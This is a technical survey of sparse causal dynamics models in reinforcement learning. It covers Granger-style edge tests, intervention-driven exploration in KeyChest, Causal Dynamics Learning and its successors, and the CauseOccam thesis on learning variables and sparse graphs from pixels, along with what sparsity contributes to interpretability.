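# Sparse causal models of reinforcement-learning environments, and what sparsity contributes to interpretability

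## Sparse causal models of an environment: the background

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. A sparse causal model of the agent's environment is a learned description in which each quantity at the next moment depends on only a few quantities now. Researchers build such models partly to learn from less data and partly in the hope that people can understand them. If those few quantities turn out to be things like a position, a health level or a number of keys, a person can follow why the model makes a given prediction.

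An agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, often an image, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. This repeats until the episode ends. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, usually with later rewards counting for less. A common simplifying assumption is that the environment is Markov, meaning that the current observation and action contain everything in the history that helps predict the next step. A single frame of a video game breaks this assumption because it does not show which way a ball is moving, so researchers usually stack several frames into one observation.

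Images contain far more numbers than are needed to describe the events in them. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021), a master's thesis on learning variables and a sparse graph together from pixels, gives the example of CartPole. In this standard test, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The image has 720,000 numbers, but four are enough for the physics: the positions and velocities of the cart and the pole.

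A dynamics model, or world model, can exploit this gap if it has three parts. An encoder E turns the observation o into a short list of numbers, the features. A next-feature predictor M takes the features and the action a and outputs the features of the next step. A reconstructor R turns features back into an observation. Chained together, they give

predicted next observation = R(M(E(o), a)).

Volodin calls the encoder a "decoder" because the environment has already encoded its simple state as an image. The reconstructor also guards against a degenerate solution in which the encoder outputs the same features for every image and the predictor is never wrong. Volodin compares this to closing one's eyes and correctly predicting darkness. Some systems reconstruct only the reward, so the encoder needs to keep only the information that matters for the task.

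### Parents, edges and a small grid world

Nothing so far makes the predictor sparse, since an ordinary neural network draws on every feature and every action for each of its outputs. A one-step structural causal model restricts the inputs. For each next-step feature i it specifies a set of parents PA_i, chosen from the current features and actions, and a function F_i of those parents alone:

next f_i = F_i(current values of PA_i).

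The general definition in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adds to each equation a noise term for outside influences. The paper also defines an intervention as replacing one equation with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged. A purely statistical model has no equivalent of an intervention because it describes only one distribution of data, whereas a causal model describes one for every possible intervention.

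The causal graph has an arrow, or edge, from each parent to the next-step variable that depends on it. Software usually represents the graph as a mask, a table of zeros and ones that switches each possible input on or off. The edge count is the number of ones. With n features and k actions there are n(n + k) possible edges, and more if the model also predicts the reward and the end of the episode. The edge count does not measure how complicated the functions F_i are or how much processing the encoder does.

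Volodin's grid world shows the bookkeeping at its simplest. An agent stands on a grid W cells wide and H cells high and has four moves: left, right, up and down. Suppose the encoder outputs the horizontal position x and the vertical position y, each counted from 1. Then

next x = max(1, min(W, x + [right] − [left])),

where a bracket equals 1 if the agent made that move and 0 otherwise, and the max and min stop the agent at the walls. The equation for y has the same form, with up, down and H. The mask is:

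| | x | y | left | right | up | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| next x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| next y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The graph has six of twelve possible edges. Two exist because each coordinate depends on its own previous value, and four because each move changes one coordinate. A larger grid has the same six edges. This graph is global, meaning that it holds over all states. In the leftmost column, moving left does nothing, so the local graph for those cells lacks the edge from that move.

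The same world can also be described by an image with one pixel per cell, lit where the agent stands. Whether a pixel is lit in the next frame depends on the move and the neighbouring pixels. Along the walls it also depends on the pixel itself, since an agent that pushes against a wall stays put. On a ten-by-ten grid, this gives 396 edges between pixels, compared with two between features when the variables are coordinates. Volodin points out that in richer images, one pixel may depend on all the pixels of the previous frame. The size of the graph therefore depends on the choice of variables, and a learner can search for variables that make the graph small.

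### From better prediction to causes

A learner also needs a way to decide whether a given edge belongs in the graph. One widely used test is Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969 for time series. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles* (Adedayo, 2025) says that one series Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Volodin applies this idea to features by comparing the lowest achievable error in predicting feature i when feature j is in a candidate set of parents with the lowest error when it is not. If the difference is below a threshold ε, j is dropped. In the grid world, adding y to the parents of next x doesn't improve the prediction, while removing the move left makes the prediction fail when the agent steps left. *Neural Granger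 Causality* (2018) builds the test into training by using one neural network for each predicted series and a penalty that pushes the incoming weights of useless inputs to zero.

However, a variable can improve prediction without being a direct cause. Adedayo lists common causes, indirect paths and badly specified models among the possible reasons. According to *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026), the step from prediction to cause depends on causal sufficiency, the assumption that the data include every common cause of the variables in the model. In Volodin's example of a game, a player who has picked up certain items can enter another room, so ammunition and position are correlated in the data. The ammunition count doesn't help a model predict the new position if its inputs include the old position, the action and the obstacles.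 If the features omit the obstacles, the count may help, and the graph then gains a spurious edge.

Reinforcement learning has two advantages over ordinary time series here. Time order fixes the direction of every edge, and the agent chooses its own actions. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) builds on the second advantage with the example of an injured hockey player, who shoots less often and also scores less often when shooting. A coach who does not know about the injury will misjudge the effect of a shot, because the injury is a hidden common cause of both the decision to shoot and the result. The player knows about the injury and can allow for it. Like the player, an agent that learns from its own experience has access to whatever determined its actions, so the frequency of an outcome after an action, given what the agent observed, equals the effect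 of that action. Volodin relies on a looser version of this idea when he treats Granger causality as a way to uncover an environment's structure.

The argument supports a causal reading of the edges that start at actions, which are four of the six edges in the grid world. It does not apply to the edges between features, because the agent cannot set a feature directly and independently of everything else. A causal reading of those edges still depends on prediction and causal sufficiency.

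Even the action edges need varied data. *WhatIf* (2026) lists among its conditions that every action in question has some chance of occurring, since a deterministic policy (a fixed rule from situation to action) provides no evidence about the actions it never takes. Suppose the agent in the grid world starts in the bottom left corner and alternates strictly between right and up. Until it reaches a wall, next x always equals y + 1, and next y always equals x. A graph with only two edges, from y to next x and from x to next y, predicts these data perfectly. Both edges are spurious and neither comes from an action, yet a penalty on edges would favour this graph over the true one, which has six. Random moves break the pattern. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows more generally that if a variable is independent of the action in some state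 under a policy that gives every action a positive probability, it is independent of the action in that state under every policy.

### The Consciousness Prior

*The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017), a short theoretical paper, is a major source of the expectation that the variables with the fewest edges will be ones people have words for. Neither a mask nor a Granger test gives any reason to expect this. A prior here is a built-in preference for some representations over others, and by "consciousness" Bengio means only attention, the handful of things a person is aware of at a given moment.

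In this proposal, one network reads the observations and maintains a very large vector of features representing everything the agent currently has information about. Another uses attention to pick a few elements of that vector and combines them into a small "conscious state". A third network, the verifier, compares an earlier conscious state with the present large vector and scores whether the two are consistent, much as one might check a forecast. In the simplest version, the agent picks some elements B, predicts some future elements A from them, and adjusts its networks to make A more probable given B. The training signal also reaches the network that produces the features, so the features are also trained to support strong predictions from few inputs. Bengio also argues that because a sentence involves only a few concepts, features that work well in small combinations are more likely to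 correspond to single words or phrases.

Bengio reported no experiments. He advised starting with toy problems where the researcher already knows which concepts should emerge, and leaving out language at first so that any success would be due to the training objective alone. Training the attention on predictive accuracy would not work, because the network would learn to attend to whatever is trivially predictable. Bengio called the choice of a better objective an open question, though he suggested that it should ultimately be the agent's reward.

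Anirudh Goyal and Bengio later restated the idea in terms of graphs in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), saying that the variables people name are linked by many small dependencies, each involving few variables. Their example is that a dropped ball will fall to the ground, a strong prediction from very little information. Nobody can predict a pixel that well from three other pixels. This is a good argument that nameable variables have sparse dependencies. The case for interpreting sparse models depends on the converse, that variables with sparse dependencies are nameable, which the example does not show. The mechanisms also differ, since Bengio's attention selects its few elements afresh at each moment, whereas the mask in CauseOccam is the same for every state. Volodin nevertheless presents the thesis as experimental support for the part of Bengio's proposal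 that connects simple dynamics with interpretable features.

### Other uses of the word "sparse"

Few edges, or model sparsity, is one of four properties that go by the name. The grid world separates them, here on ten-by-ten cells:

| | Two coordinates | One feature per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Edges from feature to feature | 2 | 396 |
| Non-zero features at any moment | 2 of 2 | 1 of 100 |
| Features that change in one step | at most 1 | at most 2 |
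| Features that a given move can change | 1 of 2 | 100 of 100 |

Feature sparsity means that few numbers in the feature vector are non-zero at a given moment. Volodin argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for simple explanations, and the table illustrates both points. One feature per cell is as sparse as a useful feature vector can be, but it reproduces the pixel image, with all its causal edges. The coordinates are not sparse, since they are never zero, but they have the simplest dynamics. He grants that sparse features help when an observation can contain only one of a few objects at a time, such as an enemy or a health bar.

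Sparsity over time means that things stay the same for long stretches and then change abruptly. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the number of edges in the graph and from whether the edges present vary with the state. Both columns of the table do well on sparsity over time, which shows that it can have little to do with the number of edges.

The effects of an action can also be sparse. Goyal and Bengio expect them to be, because an action happens at one place and time and so can directly affect very few high-level variables. A learner that ties each action to one feature would find the grid coordinates, but the rule would not require it to represent anything else well. Volodin observes that in Breakout, the Atari game in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks, such a rule picks out the paddle's position but does not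 constrain how the ball and the bricks are represented.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers who call a sparse model interpretable may mean that it has few parts. The number of edges measures this directly, and a computer can minimise that number without using any human concepts.

They may instead mean that its parts match known variables. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) formally defines a representation as disentangled if each feature encodes exactly one of the true factors behind the observations and each factor can be recovered from its own feature. An agent that had seen only red rubber balls bounce might combine colour and material in one feature, which would fail this test. In a two-by-two version of the grid world, a single feature that numbers the cells from 1 to 4 needs only five edges, one from itself and four from the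 moves. That is fewer than the coordinates need, but the model fails the test because neither coordinate has its own feature. Checking for a match requires a list of the true variables, which researchers have for environments they built themselves but rarely for others.

The most demanding sense is that a person can use the model to predict what the system will do, or to notice and correct a mistake. Only experiments with users measure this. *CausalXRL* (2026) uses a computational test that comes close. Its learned graphs are meant as readable stand-ins for a trained agent's behaviour, without claiming to recover the agent's internal reasoning, and the evaluation checks how well the models predict that behaviour in games such as LunarLander. A good score shows that the model is faithful to the agent, but not whether a reader could make the same predictions from the graph. Correction also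 depends on the features having recognisable meanings. A person shown the spurious graph from the agent that alternates right and up would reject it because height does not determine horizontal position, but only if the two features were labelled x and y.

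## Finding the causal graph when the variables are given

Learning a sparse causal model is much easier if a person supplies the variables. A researcher can write a function that reads a player's health and keys from the screen, or take positions directly from a simulator, leaving only the edges to learn. Even then, the learned graph depends as much on how the agent collects its data as on how the model learns from it.

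### KeyChest

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) studied this problem in a small grid world called KeyChest, which Volodin later reused for CauseOccam. The agent loses health at every step, and the episode ends when it reaches zero. Food restores health. Keys open chests, and each chest gives a reward. A button switches a lamp on and off, which gives no reward.

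A hand-written function turns each observation into features such as the health level and the number of keys. The model then predicts every feature at the next step as a weighted sum of the current ones:

next f = W f + b.

Training minimises the squared prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights in W and pushes the least useful ones towards zero. Each weight whose magnitude exceeds a threshold then becomes an edge in the graph. A weighted sum cannot represent an effect that occurs only when several conditions hold together, so the researchers also added hand-made features for relevant conjunctions.

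The environment has three versions. Version A scatters the items at random on a five-by-five grid. Version B has a fixed map on which the agent must pick up the key before it can reach the food. Version C is a ten-by-ten grid with the food close to the key and the chest far away. The food feature is noisy and sometimes shows food in cells that have none.

In B and C, the agent usually holds a key by the time it eats. The conjunction "food and at least one key" therefore predicts a rise in health better than the noisy food feature does, so the graph gains a spurious edge from keys to health. The agent can only expose the mistake by using its key on a chest and then eating without a key.

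### How random exploration picks the wrong feature

Volodin and colleagues isolate the problem in an example with two features and one reward. From the start state, action 2 leads directly to a state C, while action 1 leads into a corridor of n states with a state B at the far end. Taking action 2 even once in the corridor returns the agent to the start state. Leaving either B or C gives a reward of 1. The policy receives the current state, but the model receives only the features f₁ and f₂ and must predict the reward as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂.

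Feature f₁ is a slightly noisy sign of reward in both B and C, where it equals 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Feature f₂ is a perfect sign of reward in C, where it is always 1, but is useless in B, where it is always 0. Both features are 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the agent passes through B in a fraction q of episodes and through C in the rest. The expected squared error is

L = q[p + (1−p)(1−w₁)²] + (1−q)[(1−p)(1−w₁−w₂)² + p(1−w₂)²],

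and the weights that minimise it are

w₁ = q / (p + q − pq) and w₂ = 1 − (1−p)w₁.

A random policy rarely gets through the corridor, and q shrinks roughly as 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of corridor states. With ten states, q is about one in a thousand. If the sensor fails one time in ten, w₁ is about 0.01 and w₂ is about 0.99, so thresholding keeps the edge from f₂ and deletes the one from f₁. An agent that always chooses action 1 has q = 1, which gives w₁ = 1.

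More random data would not help, because the weights depend on the proportion of visits to B, not their number. A stronger preference for few edges would not help either, because "f₁ predicts the reward" and "f₂ predicts the reward" each describe a graph with one edge.

The example depends on the noise. If p = 0, the formula gives w₁ = 1 for any q above zero, so a single visit to B is enough in principle. Volodin and colleagues prove more generally that if exactly one graph predicts perfectly under every policy, random exploration finds it given unlimited data, because a random policy sometimes does whatever any other policy would do. But when even the correct model makes errors, a wrong model can have a lower average error on the data a particular policy collects.

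### The graph that survives the worst policy

To remove this dependence on the policy, the paper defines the causal graph of an environment by its worst case. Let L_π(G) be the expected squared error of graph G, with its fitted weights, on data that policy π collects. The causal graph is then

G* = argmin over G of [max over π of L_π(G)],

that is, the graph whose error under its least favourable policy is smallest. In the corridor example, a model that uses only f₁ has an error of p whichever way the agent goes. A model that uses only f₂ has an error of 1 when the agent always goes to B. The minimax definition therefore chooses f₁.

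Varied data identify the feature that works everywhere, but the L1 penalty still has a small role, which is to remove the edge from f₂. With w₁ = 1, any weight on f₂ between 0 and 2p leaves the worst-case error at p, so the definition alone does not remove that edge. The penalty does because it favors small weights, and the smallest in this range is 0.

A graph that is safe under every policy does not always describe the mechanism. In another of the paper's examples, the agent's first action leads to one of two hidden states that look identical, and each hidden state leads to its own outcome. If the agent picks the first option with probability p, the best forecast gives the two outcomes probabilities of p and 1 − p. The minimax forecast gives each a probability of one half. This limits the error under the worst policy, but the environment does not choose between the outcomes at random. The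 outcome depends on what happened one step earlier, which a model restricted to the current observation cannot represent.

### Rewarding the agent for testing an edge

Nobody can try every policy, so Volodin and colleagues approximate the worst case with a sequence of policies. The agent first explores at random, and the model learns a graph from the resulting data. An algorithm then designs an intervention reward, which encourages the agent to produce data that the current graph predicts badly. After the agent trains on this reward, the model learns a new graph from the earlier data and the new episodes together, and the cycle repeats. The agent can control the features indirectly by learning a policy that brings about a particular combination of keys and health.

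In the first design, the reward for testing an edge from f_i to f_j with a positive weight is f_i − f_j. For example, if the graph has a positive edge from keys to health, the agent gets the most reward by holding many keys while its health is low. This design more often tests the edges whose weights vary most between models trained on different parts of the data. The second design rewards the agent for bringing one feature to a chosen value while changing little else. The third rewards the agent for the model's total prediction error.

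In version A, both a random policy and a policy trained on the ordinary reward led to the true graph, because random layouts break up accidental patterns. In B and C, these two baselines almost never found it. The experiments on B ran for up to 8,000 episodes with 0, 5 or 20 interventions, and each setting had ten runs. As interventions increased, the median number of episodes needed to find the correct parents of health fell for both the edge reward and the prediction-error reward. In C, with up to 50,000 episodes, only runs with interventions found the correct graph, and more interventions gave better results.

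The prediction-error reward worked best in B. With the other two designs, the agent found the true graph quickly once it had picked the right edge or feature to test, but it often picked the wrong one. The researchers did not test these two designs extensively in C. The evidence comes from a few runs in one small world with hand-made features, but it shows that the same model and penalty can produce a right or a wrong graph depending on what the agent did.

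### From a penalty to a test for each edge

A further weakness of using a penalty became clear in a series of papers on robot manipulation. *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) simulated a robot arm at a table with three blocks: one that the arm can move, one that is fixed, and one that moves on its own. Three markers also drift around without touching anything. The state has 32 numbers and the action has four, so the mask has 32 × 36 = 1,152 entries. Each entry is on with a learned probability, an L1 penalty pushes these probabilities down, and an edge counts as present if its probability exceeds one half.

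The researchers then started the markers on the ground, where they had never been in training, and measured the log-likelihood of the predictions for everything else (higher is better). When all three markers were moved, the sparse model's score fell from 10.7 to 10.2, while the score of a dense model, which uses every input, fell from 11.0 to 1.3. The learned graph was correct when grouped by object, but it had some mistakes in the edges between individual variables.

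Those mistakes are systematic, because the penalty is the same for every edge but the benefit of an edge depends on how often it matters. The arm seldom bumps into the immovable block, so leaving out that edge reduces accuracy only slightly on average. The markers move all the time, so an edge based on even a slight accidental correlation with them can improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. In a follow-up paper, *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found both errors in the same learned graphs and replaced the penalty with a separate test for each edge.

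The test, which gives Causal Dynamics Learning its way of finding edges, compares two forecasts of a next-step variable j. One uses the action and all current variables, and the other leaves out variable i. The conditional mutual information is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to what actually happened:

CMI(i, j) = average of log [ p(next s_j | all current variables, action) / p(next s_j | the same without s_i) ].

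If this average log ratio exceeds a small threshold ε, typically 0.01 or 0.02 in these papers, the edge from i to j stays. This test is a probabilistic form of the Granger comparison. In the earlier grid world, when the agent is away from the walls and chooses among its four moves at random, the next x is certain given full information. Without the move, x falls by one, stays the same or rises by one with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the average log ratio is 1.5 log 2, or about 1.04. Leaving out y doesn't change the prediction of x, so the average log ratio is zero.

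Testing each pair of variables with a separate network would require n² networks for n variables. Causal Dynamics Learning needs only one network per predicted variable. The network converts each input into a list of numbers, takes the largest value at each position across all inputs, and forecasts from the result. Setting every number in one input's list to minus infinity removes that input, so the same network can forecast with or without it.

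Wang and colleagues prove that one such test settles each edge if the agent observes the complete state, effects come one step after their causes, and the next-step variables are independent of one another given the present. The test holds every other current variable fixed, so any remaining dependence must come from a direct edge or a hidden common cause, and observing the complete state rules out hidden causes. The proof also assumes that the data contain no coincidental independences and that no variable is redundant. If the list included two identical copies of x, either could be left out without losing information, so the test would detect no edge from either.

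Poor data can create the same redundancy. In the data from the grid-world agent that alternates right and up, x, y and the move can each be worked out from the other two. The conditional test therefore finds none of these inputs necessary, whereas a penalty on edges selects the two spurious edges. Bad data cause errors with either method, but the errors are different.

### How accurate the tested graphs are

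The 2022 paper compares the test with the L1 approach in two main environments. The robot scene now has 23 state variables. The chemical environment has ten objects, each with two coordinates and one of five colours. An action recolours one object, and the change spreads to others along a hidden graph. In the collider graph, several objects influence the same one; in the chain, each influences the next; and in the full graph, every earlier object influences every later one. In the table, recall is the share of real edges found, and precision is the share of reported edges that are real.

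| | Test: accuracy | Test: recall | Test: precision | L1: accuracy | L1: recall | L1: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.4% | 0.891 | 0.993 |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 0.992 | 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| Chemical, full | 99.1% | 0.917 | 0.968 | 97.7% | 0.794 | 0.917 |
| Robot arm | 90.2% | 0.612 | 0.980 | 84.4% | 0.459 | 0.839 |

When most possible edges are absent, even a poor graph can have high accuracy. The robot's graph has 23 × 24 = 552 possible edges, and the reported scores imply that about 135 of them are real, so a graph with no edges would be about 75 per cent accurate. The test missed nearly two-fifths of the real edges, mostly those that represent the immovable and wandering blocks obstructing the arm, because such contacts are rare. Almost all the edges it reported were real. For both methods, the researchers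 chose the threshold that gave the best match to the true graph, which cannot be done when the true graph is unknown.

Collecting better data helped a little. Wang and colleagues reward the agent when a dense forecast is more accurate than the forecast from the current graph, which suggests that the graph lacks an edge. Accuracy was 90.2 per cent with this reward, compared with 89.1 with randomly chosen skills and 88.9 with a reward for prediction error alone. The prediction-error reward resembles the one that worked best in KeyChest, but at the robot's table it led the agent to keep moving the movable block, whose motion is hard to predict, and to neglect the other blocks. Comparing two forecasts avoids this because pure noise worsens both equally.

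On familiar states, sparse and dense models predicted about equally well. When irrelevant variables took unseen values, the accuracy of the dense models fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the more complex settings, while that of Causal Dynamics Learning stayed about the same. This test favours a sparse graph by design, because it disturbs only inputs that a correct graph ignores. The disturbance in the chemical environment was also very large. At a tenth of that size, a dense graph neural network did about as well as the causal model on the collider graph.

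Neural Production Systems, an earlier architecture, forces sparsity by allowing each variable only one parent at a time. On the collider graph, where an object can have several parents, it predicted 88.0 per cent of colours correctly in familiar states and 35.7 per cent in unfamiliar ones, while Causal Dynamics Learning predicted 97.3 per cent correctly in both. In another of the paper's environments, five objects of different weights push one another around a small grid. Its designers had described edges only from heavier objects to lighter ones, but a light object against the wall can block a heavy one, so the true graph is dense. Both learning methods recovered this graph perfectly but had no advantage over a dense model.

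A correct sparse graph can also leave out the structure a reader most wants to see. In the chemical chain, a new colour spreads through all the objects within one time step. Each object's next colour depends on its neighbour's new colour, which the current state does not yet contain. In the true one-step graph, each colour therefore depends on the action and its own previous value. The graph has no edges between the colours of different objects, so it does not show the chain that the designers built.

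### Deciding which variables to drop

Once it has a graph, Causal Dynamics Learning sorts the variables by their relation to the agent's actions:

- Controllable variables are those that an action can affect, directly or through other variables. At the robot's table, these describe the arm, the gripper and the movable block.
- Action-relevant variables lie beyond the agent's control but influence controllable ones. The immovable and wandering blocks belong here because they can get in the way.
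- Action-irrelevant variables are all the others, such as the positions of the markers.

The method drops the action-irrelevant variables to form a state abstraction, a smaller description of the state that retains what the agent needs. The abstraction doesn't depend on any particular reward, so the agent can use it for lifting, stacking and other tasks. In the experiments, the agent learned to lift and stack from less data than agents with dense models. The abstraction fails if the reward depends on a dropped variable, as when a robot should open a door only if the clock shows one o'clock.

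For many tasks, Causal Dynamics Learning keeps more variables than necessary. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most tasks involve only some of the things an agent can control. It also notes that a self-driving car needs the traffic light, which the car cannot control and Causal Dynamics Learning would ignore. The paper's method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling, applies the conditional test to the reward as well. It keeps the variables that affect the reward directly, plus all the variables that affect those through the dynamics. In KeyChest, Causal Dynamics Learning would keep the lamp because the agent can switch it, and Causal Bisimulation Modeling would drop it because it has no effect on the reward. Under the method's assumptions, the variables it keeps are the smallest set that still allows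 the best possible policy. The graph of the dynamics carries over from task to task, so only the edges into the reward have to be relearned.

The method also has the network score many candidate next values and pick the best, instead of outputting one directly. Such models cope better with sudden changes, such as when a gripper touches a block. In a scene with several blocks, this raised the accuracy of the causal graph from 87.5 to 90.5 per cent. The accuracy of the resulting abstraction, meaning the share of variables correctly kept or dropped, rose far more, from 53.2 to 95.7 per cent for picking up a block and from 59.6 to 95.7 per cent for stacking. The researchers supplied the true reward edges for this comparison. One likely reason for the larger gain is that the method keeps every ancestor of the reward, so a single spurious edge can bring in a chain of unneeded variables.

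Each of five control tasks had 40 added distracting variables, half of them driven by the agent's actions. Causal Dynamics Learning has to keep that half. In all five tasks, agents using Causal Bisimulation Modeling learned at least as efficiently as those using the competing abstractions, and in three they came close to agents that had the true minimal set of variables. When irrelevant variables took on unseen values in the picking and stacking tasks, only agents using Causal Bisimulation Modeling or the true set performed about as well as before.

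### Edges between kinds of object

To handle large environments, *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024) groups objects into classes and learns one set of edges for each class or pair of classes. One example is a battle in the strategy game StarCraft between two marines and three zerglings, a type of alien, where each unit has a health, a position and an action. A graph of individual variables has 15 inputs, ten outputs and 150 possible edges. A graph of classes has only 36 possible edges, 12 within a unit and 24 between units, and this number stays the same however many marines and zerglings join the battle. The approach assumes that members of a class are interchangeable, so that swapping two zerglings makes no difference to a marine.

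In a grid world with a mouse, food, monsters and traps, the class-level method recovered the true graph exactly, while four other causal methods reached between 90.4 and 94.7 per cent accuracy. In a StarCraft mini-game with 66 variables, the method found the graph in 66 seconds, while Causal Dynamics Learning took 716. Planning with the model gave the mouse an average return of 80.1 from familiar starting states and 75.1 from unfamiliar ones. A version with the same classes but all possible edges scored 77.9 and 62.2. In the larger StarCraft game, the version with all edges scored slightly higher, at 269.8 against 266.2. Yu and colleagues suggest that the true graph there may be less sparse and that planning did not take the agent far from its training data.

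They also say that sharing edges makes the graph easier to read. This is plausible, since the single statement "a zergling's position affects a marine's health" replaces what would be six statements in the full graph. But the classes and field names come from a person's knowledge of the game.

### Abstraction by deletion

All the methods so far shrink the state description by deleting variables, without creating new ones. Causal Bisimulation Modeling, for example, passes its abstraction to the agent as a mask that sets the ignored variables to zero. The remaining variables are readable if the person who supplied them made them readable.

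A poor choice of variables can make the true graph denser, as the grid world shows. If the learner receives u = x + y and v = x − y instead of x and y, it has the same information, but each move now changes both variables. Whether a wall blocks the move also depends on both, so the true graph has all twelve possible edges instead of six. Given good data, Causal Dynamics Learning would correctly find all twelve and keep both variables, since both are controllable. It cannot discover that (u + v)/2 would be a simpler variable. To find such combinations, a learner has to change the encoder along with the graph, and the papers on all three of these later methods leave learning from images to future work.

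## CauseOccam: learning variables and a sparse graph together from pixels

CauseOccam, the system in Volodin's 2021 thesis, learns the variables and the edges at the same time by training an encoder, a dynamics model and a reconstructor together. It penalises the number of edges in the dynamics model but places no direct requirement on the features, such as being independent, being mostly zero or each responding to a single action. The name refers to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

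The penalty affects the encoder indirectly, through the prediction error. Suppose the current features are u = x + y and v = x − y, and training switches off the edge from the action "up" to the next value of u. The model now predicts u incorrectly whenever the agent moves up. CauseOccam reduces this error by gradient descent, which adjusts the encoder's weights as well. If the encoder changes its first feature from u to x, the missing edge no longer causes an error, because moving up does not change x.

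### One masked predictor per variable

CauseOccam predicts every feature at the next step, the reward, and a "done" signal that equals 1 when the episode ends. Each predicted variable z has its own neural network F_z and its own mask B_z:

predicted z = F_z([f, a] ⊙ B_z).

Here [f, a] is the list of current features and actions, with each possible action as a separate 0 or 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A zero in the mask therefore replaces the corresponding input with zero. With n features and k actions, the masks have (n + k)(n + 2) entries in total. One of Volodin's examples has two features and two actions:

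| | f₁ | f₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| next f₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| done | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This graph has six of the 16 possible edges. A person can explain how action a₁ leads to a reward by following the path from a₁ to f₁ to the reward, ignoring f₂.

The model would be even easier to read if every F_z were a weighted sum, as in the KeyChest study, and only the encoder were non-linear. Volodin proves that this is impossible even for a corridor of three cells with a wall at each end. In a linear model, the next features equal M f plus a fixed vector for the chosen action. Moving left from cell 1 and moving left from cell 2 both end in cell 1, so M f must be the same for both cells. Moving right from either cell must then also give the same features. Those moves end in cells 2 and 3, so these two cells would have identical features.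 CauseOccam therefore uses neural networks with several layers as its predictors.

The thesis considers only deterministic Markov environments, where a perfect forecast is possible in principle. In a random environment, the model would need noise variables as additional inputs.

### Edges as a stand-in for program length

The ideal measure of simplicity for Volodin is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so he uses the number of edges instead:

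K(B) = sum of ‖B_z‖₀ over all predicted variables z,

where ‖B_z‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask for z.

A full description of the model would also have to include the encoder and the functions F_z. Volodin leaves them out partly because nobody has a measure of a neural network's complexity that is easy to optimise. One candidate is the size of the network's derivatives, but this would rate sin(x) as simpler than x wherever its curve is flatter. He also argues that a network of fixed size can only compute functions of limited complexity, so the omitted terms are bounded. Finally, he suggests that the encoder's complexity could be left out of each game's total, since people use the same visual system for every new game.

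An edge count is informative only if the encoder and the predictors have limited capacity. If the encoder can pack the whole state into one number, and the agent follows a deterministic policy, three edges are enough for any deterministic environment. They run from that number to its own next value, to the reward and to the done flag. No action needs an edge, because the state already determines the action. Volodin suggests first training models without the sparsity penalty, choosing the simplest one that fits the data, and only then running CauseOccam.

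### An error measure without units

CauseOccam measures prediction quality by relative squared error. For a quantity y with forecasts ŷ,

ρ(y, ŷ) = average of [(y − ŷ) / σ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation of y. If y never changes, the formula uses 1 in place of σ. The best constant forecast has a relative error of 1, so a useful model should score well below that.

An ordinary squared error would depend on the scale of the features, which the encoder sets. The encoder could divide every feature by 1,000, and the reconstructor could multiply by 1,000 to recover the image. This would cut the squared error by a factor of a million without improving any prediction. The relative error would stay the same because σ would shrink in proportion. For example, if the true values are 0 and ε and the forecasts are ε and 0, the relative error is 4 for any nonzero ε.

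A relative error that looks small can still mean frequent mistakes. A coordinate that is equally likely to take any of 20 values has a variance of about 33, so a forecast that is off by one cell a third of the time has a relative error of only 0.01. Volodin calculates that the relative error has to be about 0.0015 to keep wrong forecasts to one in 20.

### Why one error term is not enough

CauseOccam has four losses, the quantities that training tries to make small. Three of them are relative errors averaged over the agent's experience. With E for the encoder, M for the masked dynamics model and R for the reconstructor, they are:

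- reconstruction: L_rec = ρ(o, R(E(o)));
- fit in feature space: L_feat = ρ(E(next o), M(E(o), a));
- fit in observation space: L_obs = ρ(next o, R(M(E(o), a))).

If L_rec and L_feat are exactly zero, L_obs is zero too, because a perfect forecast of the features passes through a perfect reconstructor. Real training stops at small errors above zero, which leaves room for bad solutions. Volodin describes three, and no single loss excludes them all:

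| | L_rec | L_feat | L_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder outputs a constant | about 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| The reconstructor does the predicting | 0 | very large | 0 |
| One feature nearly hides a coordinate | 0 | close to 0 | large |

If the encoder outputs the same features for every image and the model does not have to predict the reward or done, L_feat is zero even with no edges in the graph. But the reconstructor can then do no better than output the average image, so L_rec and L_obs are both about 1. L_obs alone would exclude this solution, but L_rec speeds up training because the reconstructor can learn from current images without waiting for a good dynamics model.

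The example of a reconstructor that does the predicting uses the two-by-two grid world. The encoder outputs the correct coordinates x and y, and the dynamics model computes

next x = x + 10[up] − 10[down] and next y = y + 10[right] − 10[left].

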